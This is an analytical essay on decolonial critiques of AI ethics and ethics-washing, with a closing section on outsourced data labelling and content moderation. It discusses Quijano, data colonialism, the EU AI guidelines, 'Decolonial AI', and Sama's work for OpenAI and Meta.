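# Decolonial critiques of AI ethics and the risk of ethics-washing

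## Colonialism, coloniality and ethics-washing

Decolonial critics of AI ethics trace the way companies build and sell artificial intelligence back to patterns of power and extraction that European empires established. They come from sociology, law, philosophy and computer science, and they ask who owns AI systems, who does the low-paid work of preparing the data, and whose idea of fairness the designers had in mind. Some also distrust the proposed remedies, because a company can publish ethical principles and hire a diverse team to oversee them, and a research conference can fill its programme with panels on race, without changing ownership, pay or who makes the decisions. Much of this literature is therefore about how to tell whether anything has changed when an AI company or conference speaks of race, power and inclusion.

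The answer depends on what one thinks needed changing, and decolonial writers' account of that predates the AI industry.

### Colonialism and coloniality

Colonialism is rule over another people's land, labour and institutions, and it usually involves extracting wealth. As a formal system it is mostly over. Most of the Americas broke away from Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and most of Asia and Africa did so after the Second World War. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007; Spanish original c. 1990) that colonial rule created hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that survived independence. He called these hierarchies coloniality.

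In Quijano's account, colonisers divided the world's population by race into "whites", "Indians", "Negroes" and other supposed kinds, treated the differences as natural, and assigned work accordingly, with wages for some and serfdom or slavery for others. His evidence that this order persists is that most of the world's exploited people still belong to the groups into which colonisers classified the conquered. This global pattern does not establish how the past produced any particular inequality today, and Quijano himself granted that coloniality is not the only way some peoples exploit others. Anyone who applies the idea to a data-labelling contract in Nairobi still has to show how that contract is connected to colonialism.

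In later work, Quijano argued that people struggle for control of four areas of life: labour, sex, collective authority, and subjectivity, which includes how people understand themselves and one another and what counts as knowledge. In *The Coloniality of Gender* (2008), the philosopher María Lugones adopted this scheme but found its treatment of sex too narrow. She objected that Quijano pictured a dispute among men over access to women, and that he took for granted a patriarchal order of two biological sexes that was itself part of what colonial rule imposed.

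The four areas can be used to ask an AI company checkable questions that a statement about inclusion does not answer. Who labels its data, and on what terms? Who outside management can stop a product? Whose languages and categories do its systems treat as standard, and do those systems sort everyone into two sexes?

Most of Quijano's essay is about knowledge. Colonisers suppressed local ways of knowing but took what was useful to them, such as skills in mining and farming. In his reading, European philosophy came to divide the world into subjects who know and objects that they study, and it placed the colonised among the objects. Later the colonisers taught some of their own learning, "in a partial and selective way", to draw some of the dominated into their institutions. European culture became attractive because it gave access to power. If Quijano is right, bringing a few people from a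 subordinate group into a powerful institution may help preserve a hierarchy, depending on what the newcomers can decide.

Decolonisation, in its plainest sense, means political independence, but several of its best-known writers thought independence was not enough. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who joined Algeria's struggle against France, warned in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) that a national middle class might simply take over the settlers' posts. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o focused on language in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986). Teachers at colonial schools had punished children for speaking Gikuyu, and the children learned to see themselves through English. Ngũgĩ turned to writing in Gikuyu. The Cameroonian thinker Achille Mbembe, who draws on both men, adds that recovering a centre of one's own does not mean shutting out European thought. Institutions and people's understanding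 of themselves can therefore change separately. For example, a chatbot that speaks excellent Swahili might help the language flourish even if people in California still make every decision about the chatbot.

### The data colonialism thesis

Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, extend this history to the present. They argue that companies now appropriate human life, in the form of data, as a resource for profit, and they call this data colonialism. Others had used the phrase as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias (2019) insisted in *Making data colonialism liveable* that they meant it literally.

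The argument starts from the economic history of European and North American industry, which grew on land, cotton and forced labour from the colonies. A history of capitalism that treats colonialism as a mere prelude therefore leaves out part of how capitalism worked. Couldry and Mejias think a comparable seizure began about thirty years ago, when computer networks started to record nearly everything people did on them and commercial firms took control of those networks. *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* (2024) gives the examples of a worker whose employer scores every movement, a child whose mistakes an educational platform keeps a permanent record of, and a woman whose fitness app sells her records. Each has entered what Couldry and Mejias call a data relation, in which a company can turn data from ordinary activity into value. Habit and law then make this arrangement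 look natural. The industry treats data as "just there" and without an owner, much as colonisers once treated land.

On this view, the older colonialism continues in its function. A few people take a resource on an enormous scale, bring those who supply it under outside control, and justify the taking by claiming superior knowledge, formerly in the name of progress and science and now in the name of Big Data. Couldry and Mejias apply the same reasoning to generative AI. They write that coloniality most clearly explains why AI companies see fit to treat everything humanity has produced as material for their models.

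Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, list three differences between data colonialism and historical colonialism. Physical violence plays a smaller part in establishing data colonialism. Power has two centres, China and the West. The new methods of control may also disrupt ways of life less visibly and over a different span of time, though Couldry and Mejias still expect the effects to be deep. Their thesis also covers people in rich countries, since anyone with a phone can be a source of data, but they expect the worst effects where data extraction meets the legacy of historical colonialism. In an interview with Anna D'Alton of the *LSE Review of Books*, they mention the moderator in the Philippines who watches violent videos for very low wages so that users elsewhere need not see them.

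One drawback of such breadth is that a single word covers both a Londoner's step count and a Filipino moderator's trauma, and other scholars dispute whether the comparison with colonialism holds. The vocabulary has spread nonetheless. *Digital Bandung*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, calls this language of empire common and "even unavoidable", and notes that the 2018 article in which Couldry and Mejias introduced their thesis has more than 2,000 citations. In October 2025 Couldry gave a conference keynote in Bremen, which Bruns (2025) reported in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*.

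Couldry and Mejias disagree with critics who blame a few rogue firms and hope to reform them. Corporate ethics programmes generally make the more comfortable assumption that the business is sound and its conduct needs guidance.

### AI ethics and the charge of washing

AI ethics gained its own budgets and job titles after about 2016. That year, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and several of the largest technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to discuss good practice. Computer scientists developed mathematical definitions of fairness and measured how a system's errors affected different groups. In 2018 they launched a yearly conference on the subject. Companies and governments issued lists of principles. Some firms also set up ethics boards, with mixed results. Google announced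 an outside advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees protested one of its members.

"Ethics-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using the language or institutions of ethics to gain legitimacy or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credited the term to Chris Marsden, who had spoken at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner argued that politicians who could not or would not regulate technology had turned to ethics as a soft substitute, which was industry self-regulation under a new name. He described a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without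 a legal basis.

A second example in Wagner's essay was the European Commission's plan to draw up ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not simply enforce the Charter. Once the Commission restated rights as voluntary principles, they became "potential" rights that no one could enforce in court. Wagner did not reject ethics as such, but he proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, including early and regular engagement with everyone affected, independent outside oversight, published reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict.

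The Commission published its guidelines in April 2019. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including those from lobbying associations, and four specialists in ethics among the 52 members of the expert group that worked on them. The group had asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and systems that conceal that they are machines. By Metzinger's account, industry members pressed until the term was removed from the document. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, also said that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had worked to remove it.

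Metzinger named this practice ethics-washing. He told university leaders that month that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) agreed with him, but Häggström had helped with draft passages that the group did not adopt, so he was not a detached observer either.

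The testimony is good evidence of who took part and what was removed from the text, but weaker evidence of motive. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, and an industry employee had helped to write the red lines. Not every deletion came from business. Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless a passage on long-term risks was removed. In his newspaper commentary, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" and also the best document of its kind in the world.

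### Deception, sincere failure and partial reform

Metzinger's two judgments are compatible, but the word "washing" covers quite different situations, which makes it hard to accept both.

One form of ethics-washing is deliberate deception, in which a company funds an ethics institute or joins a consultation in order to delay a law. Metzinger accused companies of this. Proving it requires evidence of intent, such as internal messages or lobbying against rules the company praises in public. A company's silence about its motives, or a weak result, is not enough.

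Many people who propose ethical frameworks think long and hard about them, as Wagner acknowledged, but even sincere work may fail to influence the decisions that matter. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and two colleagues tested a modest version of this concern by giving software engineering students and professional developers hypothetical workplace dilemmas and telling some of them to consider their profession's code of ethics. The code had no observable effect on the answers, even though nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive anyone. Hypothetical dilemmas are a poor substitute for real work, however, and the experiment did not test a code backed by penalties.

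Partial reform is a separate case because it does change something. The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned parts of the abandoned red lines into binding law. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and in most cases requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military systems. The ethics debate under way in 2019 did not prevent regulation, although it may well have delayed it. In the interview with D'Alton, Couldry and Mejias accept that Europe's new laws will inconvenience the largest companies, but they object that the laws aim to make data and AI markets fairer without challenging the growth of data extraction. Calling such a law a sham is inaccurate, and critics who call it insufficient have to say what it leaves in place.

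Confusing these cases lets a company answer a complaint about its structure by pointing to the good character of its staff. It also encourages what Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls "ethics bashing", the dismissal of moral philosophy along with its misuse. The charge of participation-washing, where people take part but control little, requires the same care.

Much of the decolonial critique applies whether or not companies mean well. Couldry and Mejias expect little from some companies behaving more ethically than others, because they see the data business itself as extraction, whoever runs it. Similarly, the hierarchies Quijano describes can persist without anyone intending harm once institutions reproduce them. A critic who argues this way doesn't need to prove bad motives, but does need to compare ownership, working conditions and decision rights before and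 after a company adopts its principles, and show that they have not changed.

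## How decolonial language can become a facade

Some of the researchers who brought decolonial theory into AI worked for the kind of company it criticises. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac urged their field to use the history of colonialism to foresee harm that AI systems might do. Mohamed and Isaac were at Google's DeepMind, and Png was at the University of Oxford. They added a note that the opinions were their own. Their jobs don't affect whether the argument is right, but they make the paper a good case for examining what a company gives up when its staff adopt this vocabulary.

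### What "Decolonial AI" proposed

Mohamed and colleagues applied Quijano's idea of coloniality to software. Their term "algorithmic coloniality" describes how algorithms allocate resources, influence behaviour and reinforce discrimination along divisions that colonial rule established. They divide it into oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

Algorithmic oppression is the unjust subordination of one social group to another through automated systems. For example, hate-speech detectors have marked the everyday language of Black and queer people as toxic.

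In algorithmic exploitation, a company or institution takes unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. It chose Nigeria and Kenya partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would cause trouble at home. The claim that the tools were tested for later use fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after Donald Trump's election and more than a year after the Brexit referendum.

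Algorithmic dispossession happens when regulation concentrates power, assets or rights in a minority. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they did not think it reflected their interests. Their refusal is evidence of a dispute over the rules more than of a loss that has already happened.

In response, the paper offers three "tactics", a word its authors chose because they did not claim to have a conclusive solution. One is a critical technical practice, an idea from Philip Agre, who worked in AI before becoming a critic of it. Developers continue to build systems but keep examining the assumptions and values they put into them. Some of this work can use AI. For example, researchers had used machine learning to look for disparities in psychiatric readmission by race, gender and type of health insurance.

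Another tactic is reverse tutelage. Historians of empire have shown that colonised people changed opinion in the colonising countries through revolt and organisation, so the centre learned from the periphery. Mohamed and colleagues want AI developers to learn from the periphery too, through dialogue, joint design, and documentation of what a dataset or model leaves out. In one successful example they give, people whom a toxicity-scoring system had misjudged exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later releases.

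The remaining tactic is to renew "affective and political communities", which means replacing the developer's benevolence with friendship and solidarity between the people who make AI and the people who live with it. The paper points to existing groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers. It also says communities need ownership of the technology and mechanisms "to contest, redress and reverse technological interventions".

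That last phrase would require far more of a company than the rest, because a community that can reverse a deployment has power over the firm that made it. But the paper doesn't say who could invoke such a mechanism or what would oblige a company to obey. DeepMind could leave out the part about reversal, document its models, hold dialogues and hire more widely, and truthfully report that it was following much of the programme. Mohamed and colleagues saw some of this danger and warned against "predatory inclusion", in which an institution brings marginalised people into a process that keeps harming them.

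### Doubts about the word

Two years earlier, in 2018, Mohamed wrote that he was torn over whether AI researchers should talk about decolonisation at all. The field already worked on fairness, safety and transparency, and he wondered what another name would add. He thought people too often used "decolonisation" as political symbolism or to mark an enemy. He was more worried that it was replacing "transformation", the word used in South Africa, where he comes from, for the overhaul of institutions after apartheid. He feared that talking about decolonisation could distract people from that work and delay it. He asked people to use simpler language and say exactly what they want.

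Mohamed drew here on Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), which has become the standard text against loose use of the term. Tuck and Yang were writing about education in settler countries such as the United States, where the colonisers came to stay. They argue that decolonisation there has to include giving land back to Indigenous peoples, "all of the land, and not just symbolically". At education conferences they kept hearing speakers call, almost casually, for decolonising schools or students' thinking. Many of these speakers never mentioned Indigenous peoples, or that the conference was held on colonised land. Tuck and Yang don't count how many speakers did this, so their evidence is their own testimony as experienced observers.

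In "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor", Tuck and Yang describe several "moves to innocence", ways for settlers to relieve their guilt without giving anything up. One is "conscientization", in which people develop a critical consciousness and treat it as a substitute for returning land. The critical technical practice in *Decolonial AI* is open to this objection because it consists largely of self-examination. A developer can learn to ask whose values a dataset contains and still keep building the same product for the same owner.

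Tuck and Yang rightly don't apply their definition everywhere. They say that where colonisers extracted wealth without settling, decolonisation could involve the formerly colonised seizing that wealth. For a data labeller in Kenya, the corresponding demand might concern pay or a share in ownership. Even so, their definition excludes much of what is now called decolonisation. *Decolonising AI*, from BILT, a teaching institute at the University of Bristol, discusses proposals to use AI to preserve dying languages and to help marginalised communities reach distant archives, and asks whether such admirable goals are wholly decolonial. By Tuck and Yang's standard, these goals are good but should be called something else.

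### How the facade is supposed to work

Rachel Adams, a South African scholar then at the think tank Research ICT Africa, applied these doubts to AI. "Decolonial thought is far more than a tool to problematize AI", she wrote in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Decolonized?* (2021). She feared that reformers in industry and government would absorb it as one more method for improving their products. Adams also sees a colonial way of reasoning in AI ethics itself. She asked her readers to imagine a future without AI, a project that AI companies are unlikely to fund much work on.

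In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), Warmhold Mollema, a philosopher at Utrecht University, wrote that a programme of ethics and participation that ignores resource extraction reduces decolonisation to a social tool of limited use. Race and historical power could then be "merely name-dropped as an ethics-washing facade".

Neither of them sets out the mechanism in full, but the warning seems to rest on an argument like this:

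1. A company can adopt decolonial vocabulary at little cost.
2. Redistributing ownership, pay or decision rights would cost it a great deal.
3. The vocabulary earns the company legitimacy.
4. People who would otherwise have demanded redistribution therefore press for it less.

Decolonial vocabulary is easy to adopt partly because it can describe very different degrees of change. Mohamed and colleagues describe one version of decolonising knowledge that stops treating the West as the model for everything, and an "additive-inclusive" version that keeps existing knowledge and makes room for other approaches. An employer can fund the additive version from a training budget and still call it decolonising. Real change is expensive, and Mollema observes that the people driving the AI economy have no direct interest in altering its material basis. That basis is large. *The Global Empire of AI* (2025),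 the University of Cape Town's account of the launch of Adams's later book *The New Empire of AI*, lists rare minerals, undersea cables, and data centres that consume energy and water.

Mollema supports his claim about legitimacy with a historical precedent. He cites the historian Adom Getachew on the period when African colonies were becoming independent. The imperial powers adopted the word "decolonisation" and presented it as the natural outcome of empire, the last stage in spreading civilisation, while they kept the new states economically dependent. Powerful institutions have therefore used the word before while keeping much of their advantage. But the new states did gain their own governments and votes at the United Nations, so the change was much more than a facade. Getachew's history also concerns diplomacy between states, which may be a poor guide to what happens after a laboratory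 publishes a paper.

The fourth claim matters most. It is an empirical claim, but Mollema names no AI company that adopted decolonial language and then faced weaker demands from workers, campaigners or legislators. He says only that this "could" happen. To show that it does, a researcher would have to record what people demanded of a company before and after it adopted the language, and compare the change with that at a similar company that did not. Even then, demands might fall for other reasons, such as layoffs or a campaign group running out of money. Counting the AI ethics papers that mention race without analysing it shows how those papers use the language, but doesn't measure the pressure on companies.

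Decolonial language could also help critics hold a company to account. In 1975 the Soviet government signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included human rights promises it had little intention of keeping. The next year dissidents in Moscow formed a group to document how the government broke them. The authorities imprisoned several members, but critics at home and abroad could now quote a text the government had signed. A company that publicly commits to undoing colonial patterns gives its data workers a similar text to quote. *Decolonial AI* (Woodgate, 2024) summarises the Data Ethics Club's discussion of the 2020 paper. Members of the club, a group of data practitioners, thought the decolonial lens could open more direct routes to activism. My guess is that a great deal depends on whether outsiders can check and enforce the commitment, but nobody in this literature has tested that.

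Mollema proposes understanding decolonisation as "disenclosure", a term that Mbembe borrowed from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy. In Mbembe's account, colonial rule enclosed land and used race to separate the people who counted as fully human from everyone else, and decolonisation removes these enclosures. Mollema applies this idea to the political, ecological and epistemic barriers that AI creates or reinforces. Biometric systems that stop people from moving are a political barrier, mining that ruins land in poor countries for the benefit of rich ones is an ecological barrier, and software that treats Western knowledge as universal is an epistemic one.

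Mollema's concept of "disenclosure" offers some protection against name-dropping. He says that whether a system counts as decolonial depends on who makes it, where and from what resources, and on the policies in force where people use it. Holding a conference panel on race would not meet those criteria. But he sets no threshold for meeting them, and he leaves it to later work to turn the concept into lasting change. Companies can also adopt the word "disenclosure" as easily as "decolonial", and those that want more data have long favored openness. A community that keeps recordings of its language out of a training set is creating a barrier, perhaps for excellent reasons. Mollema wants to abolish only oppressive barriers, so someone still has to decide which barriers are oppressive.

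### Reverse tutelage and reform from within

Mollema is sceptical of reverse tutelage for a related reason. The idea divides the world into a centre and a periphery, as some mid-twentieth-century economists did, and he fears it will revive the story of a generous North that "allows" the South to take part alongside it. The centre invites the periphery to teach it and can ignore what it is taught. In the toxicity case, the developers decided whether to act on what users had found.

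Mollema does not want to drop reverse tutelage altogether. People who suffer from a system often notice its faults first, and he would keep the idea as a contest between those who dominate AI and any group it affects, including groups in rich countries. He mentions the computing scholar Dan McQuillan's proposal for "people's councils" of workers or residents that would act as a counterforce to companies and governments. Such a council would differ from an advisory panel if it could act without the company's permission.

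Mohamed and Isaac may agree with much of this. When Mollema warns that industry can co-opt participation, he cites a 2022 paper they helped write, so working at DeepMind evidently did not stop them from publishing the point.

There is a serious case for working inside AI companies. Mohamed and colleagues argue that AI researchers exercise power whenever they decide what goes into a dataset and what counts as valid knowledge. Someone will make those decisions, and outsiders usually learn of them after the product is released. Fixing a toxicity filter also helps the people it had been silencing, whoever owns the company. Mollema thinks that decolonising AI has limited value unless it is revolutionary, but he ends his paper by saying that the biggest challenge is to convince those who shape AI development. Convincing them would be hard without sympathetic people inside the companies.

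The practitioners in the Data Ethics Club were in roughly the position that this case describes. Woodgate reports that they found the tactics somewhat effective and wanted to use them, but described existing efforts in their own workplaces as superficial. They said that academics who took the time to do things properly would fall behind less scrupulous colleagues, and that some product managers in industry were responsible for only a single button. They expected little to change without regulation as long as "number go up" was the main motive. This was one conversation among a handful of people, most of them at universities, so it illustrates the obstacles practitioners see but doesn't show how common they are.

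The end of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council in 2022 shows how weak an adviser's position can be. Eirliani Abdul Rahman, who sat on the council, describes it in *Amok & Coding Back*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science. A month after Elon Musk bought the company, she asked fellow members who shared her concerns to resign together, arguing that "Power would come in numbers". Only two joined her. They cited research that found slurs against Black Americans had risen by 202 per cent since the takeover. Four days after they resigned, Twitter dissolved the council. Its members could give advice or leave, and the new owner needed neither their advice nor their presence. An insider with a contract, a union or a legal right to block a release would have been in a stronger position, so the episode is evidence against advisory roles more than against reform from within.

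Reformers who want companies to listen often argue that decolonisation will make AI work better. *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (Zimeta, 2023) makes that case in its headline, and says that data gaps, Western bias and extractive business models limit what AI can do. This argument gives a company a reason to act that its shareholders will accept. That reason may be enough to close data gaps, since a speech recogniser that understands more accents has more customers. But companies with extractive business models profit from paying little for data and labour, and the promise of better AI gives them no motive to stop.

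*Wisdom of not knowing and decolonial AI*, an essay from the Gunda Werner Institute, a feminist institute in Germany, argues against the idea that one must either refuse technology or let it co-opt one's politics. It treats decolonial work as a continuous practice that includes "leaving what was built (and co-opted) to start over". This approach is sensible for an activist, but it suits a community less well if the co-opted system already holds its data.

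### Does the comparison with colonialism hold?

If the comparison with colonialism is loose, critics as well as companies are using the word for its effect. The usual objection to the comparison is that European empires killed and enslaved people on an enormous scale, while a company that records what someone clicks on does neither. Couldry and Mejias partly concede this.

Mollema concedes much less. He calls it "laughable" to claim that these technologies operate outside the colonial sphere of violence merely because extracting data does not maim anyone directly. Governments use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, and he thinks these harms resemble colonial policing in particular. One of his examples is Israel's use of facial recognition to watch Palestinians, which Amnesty International documented in 2023. Another is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which he blames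 for burdening minority families with unfair debts and separating them from their children. He names the wrong system, since those harms came from the tax authority's pursuit of parents who had claimed childcare benefit. But that authority also used an algorithm to score risk, so the case still supports his point.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that AI has nothing to do with state violence. It is a weaker defense of the idea of data colonialism, because it shifts the focus from the collection of data to how police and armies use it. A fitness app that sells its users' records, for example, is still not violent. Mollema also makes his position harder to defend by agreeing with the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni that coloniality and colonialism tend to refer to the same situation. Without Quijano's distinction between the two, a critic has to defend the claim that colonialism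 itself never ended.

Another version of the comparison avoids the problem because it rests on economics and doesn't require violence. Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* argues that when a small group such as Silicon Valley venture capitalists holds the capital, its views determine which AI systems get built for the whole world, without regard to what people elsewhere want. The article calls this "economic colonialism in a new guise". But investors also decide what gets built for people in Ohio, and most people would call that capitalism. To justify calling it colonialism, one has to show that colonial history explains who holds the capital or who has no say.

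Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University, makes that demand of decolonial scholarship in general. (Mollema cites a different philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, who wrote *Reconsidering Reparations*.) *Against Decolonisation* (Táíwò, 2022) accepts the word "decolonisation" when it means that a colony becomes self-governing. Táíwò rejects the wider use, which he says would force former colonies to renounce every idea, language and institution with the slightest trace of the colonial past. In his view, the word has become a catch-all that people often use to perform morality or authenticity, and scholars can do most of their work without it. Mohamed had a similar thought about AI in 2018.

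Táíwò acknowledges that colonialism did lasting damage. As a schoolboy in Ibadan, he spent a week practising French on visitors from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, while they practised English on him and his friends. On the last evening they discovered that most of them spoke Yoruba. But he wants scholars to specify "in each case exactly how colonialism features in the explanation" and why that explanation is better than the alternatives.

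He also thinks that blaming colonialism for everything belittles the colonised, who took what they could use and made it their own. His example is the musician King Sunny Adé, whose large band combined Yoruba music with electric and Hawaiian guitars. Not everything that came from abroad was colonial, either. Táíwò told Times Higher Education that Christian missions led by African returnees brought modernity to West Africa in the early nineteenth century, and that colonial rule then "subverted modernity in Africa". By the same reasoning, a Nigerian engineer does not submit to American rule by adapting an American model.

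His demand exposes a weakness in the Cambridge Analytica case. Mohamed and colleagues say that the firm went to Kenya and Nigeria partly because data protection law was weak there, but the United States had no general federal privacy law either. They also report that the data company Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. Firms look for places where nobody will stop them, including in rich countries. Mohamed and colleagues connect New Orleans to a longer history of experiments on African Americans, which may explain who was harmed there but not why the law was weak in Kenya.

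Not all reviewers accept Táíwò's conclusion. Marshall (2022), in *Decolonization and its discontents*, found his argument lively but flawed. *For Modernity* (2023), a review on the American Philosophical Association's blog, agreed with him in rejecting the wider sense of decolonisation but doubted that this was enough reason to abandon the word. His criticism also targets only part of the field, since neither the additive version of decolonising knowledge in *Decolonial AI* nor the disenclosure that Mollema takes from Mbembe requires purging Western ideas.

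Decolonial critics of AI come closest to meeting Táíwò's demand when they write about labour. Mohamed and colleagues cite research that links colonial history to how countries regulate work and enforce their rules today. They also cite a 2012 study by the economists Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego, who compared regions of the Americas and found that the kind of work colonisers had organised in a place helped explain its prosperity centuries later. Neither finding settles a particular case, but together they give critics a causal path to trace, from colonial institutions to weak labour protection to a company that chooses a country because of it, and evidence could disprove any of its links.

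## Data work behind systems sold as ethical

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) looked for colonial patterns in the labour and materials that AI depends on. The "matrix" refers to Quijano's four areas of control, and they concentrate on two, labour (together with natural resources) and knowledge. They argue that AI's supply chain follows the routes of colonial trade, and that an international division of labour moves value from workers in poorer countries to Western technology companies. They also argue that the industry presents Western knowledge as universal and so pushes aside other ways of understanding the world.

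An ethics statement can leave out most of this by focusing on other issues. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making advanced AI safe and spreading the benefits to all of humanity, but it contains no commitment to the people who label the data or live near the mines.

Chatbots run on hardware made with metals from distant mines. About 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, comes from Africa, and Muldoon and Wu link rising demand for it to polluted water in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Mining at Bayan Obo in northern China has left enormous lakes of toxic waste. Computing also uses a great deal of electricity and water. Google attributed 15 per cent of its energy use to machine learning in figures that predate ChatGPT. Muldoon and Wu found no total for the whole field, though Google's published figure shows that there is not complete secrecy. But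 a company can report its energy use separately from its ethical principles, and a product can meet those principles however much power it uses. Bayan Obo also fits the colonial account awkwardly, because China is one of the two centres of AI power and the damage is on its own territory.

### Who does the work and who keeps the value

Muldoon and Wu compare the AI industry to the racial division of labour that Quijano described, whose profits went to Western Europe. Technology companies, most of them American, commission data labelling and content moderation mostly from poorer countries, while their own engineers hold the stable, well-paid jobs. Some workers in those countries have contracts with outsourcing firms. Others are self-employed and find small tasks on online platforms, which pay per task, conceal workers' identities and give them little contact with clients. The company that ordered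 the labels keeps them and whatever the finished model earns.

Muldoon and Wu cite an estimate that preparing data takes up more than 80 per cent of the time in most machine-learning projects.

India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines have some of the largest concentrations of platform workers, but so does the United States. An American who labels images for a few cents each does the same job for the same clients. Muldoon and Wu rely mainly on other people's research, and they don't test whether colonial history explains where the work is done better than low wages do. In Kenya, one colonial link is clear. British rule left English as a language of schools and offices, so Kenyans can label text for an American chatbot. That helps explain why the work reached Nairobi, but it doesn't explain the low pay.

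### Labelling text for OpenAI

The outsourcing firm Sama is based in San Francisco and employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India. It marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama for work to make ChatGPT safer. An earlier model, GPT-3, was trained on text from the internet and was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. OpenAI wanted to train a second AI system to detect such text, and needed examples already labelled by people to do so.

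Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project for TIME from payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers, in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read passages of between 100 and more than 1,000 words, some of which described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail. Employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

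OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work. The most junior labellers, who made up the majority, earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, including a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Senior staff who checked the labels could earn up to $2. Sama gave a higher range, from $1.46 to $3.74, but declined to say which jobs paid the most. It also said the $12.50 had to cover premises, benefits and managers, so the difference between the fee and the wage was not all profit. Perrigo compares the pay with the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour, but minimum wages are normally stated before tax, so the real gap was probably smaller than it looks.

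All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read. They described the counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, because managers wanted them to get through more text. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

The workers also had little control over what their labels meant. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether a rape scene still counted as sexual violence if the victim later seemed to respond willingly. The document containing her question has no answer to it. Muldoon and Wu's point about knowledge applies here on a small scale, because a worker in Nairobi had noticed a real difficulty but people in San Francisco defined the categories.

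OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. This reply lets a company take credit for a safer product while treating the working conditions behind that safety as its supplier's responsibility. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, had already warned that such workers faced precarious conditions and that the industry might be hiding how much it relied on them. The Partnership, an ethics organisation, had identified the problem but could not make a member act on the warning.

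The project ended in early 2022. Sama had also begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and it said it cancelled all the work after OpenAI sent instructions that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Employees said managers gave them another reason, TIME's recent exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. When Sama told staff it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, they replied that the job was "a way to provide for our families". Most moved to projects that paid less, and some lost their jobs. Sama may well have been right to stop, but the workers had no more say in ending the project than in starting it.

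### Moderating for Meta

Sama's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, was much larger. From 2019, Sama's staff in Nairobi reviewed violent and sexual posts from across Africa and decided which ones Facebook should remove. One moderator told a Kenyan court that on his first day he watched Boko Haram militants in Nigeria murder five men, and that nobody had warned him at his interview. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) summarises his testimony and the moderators' allegation that they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. The moderators also allege that they received worse psychiatric care. Lower rents in Nairobi might justify part of the difference in pay, but they would not justify worse care for people who watch the same videos.

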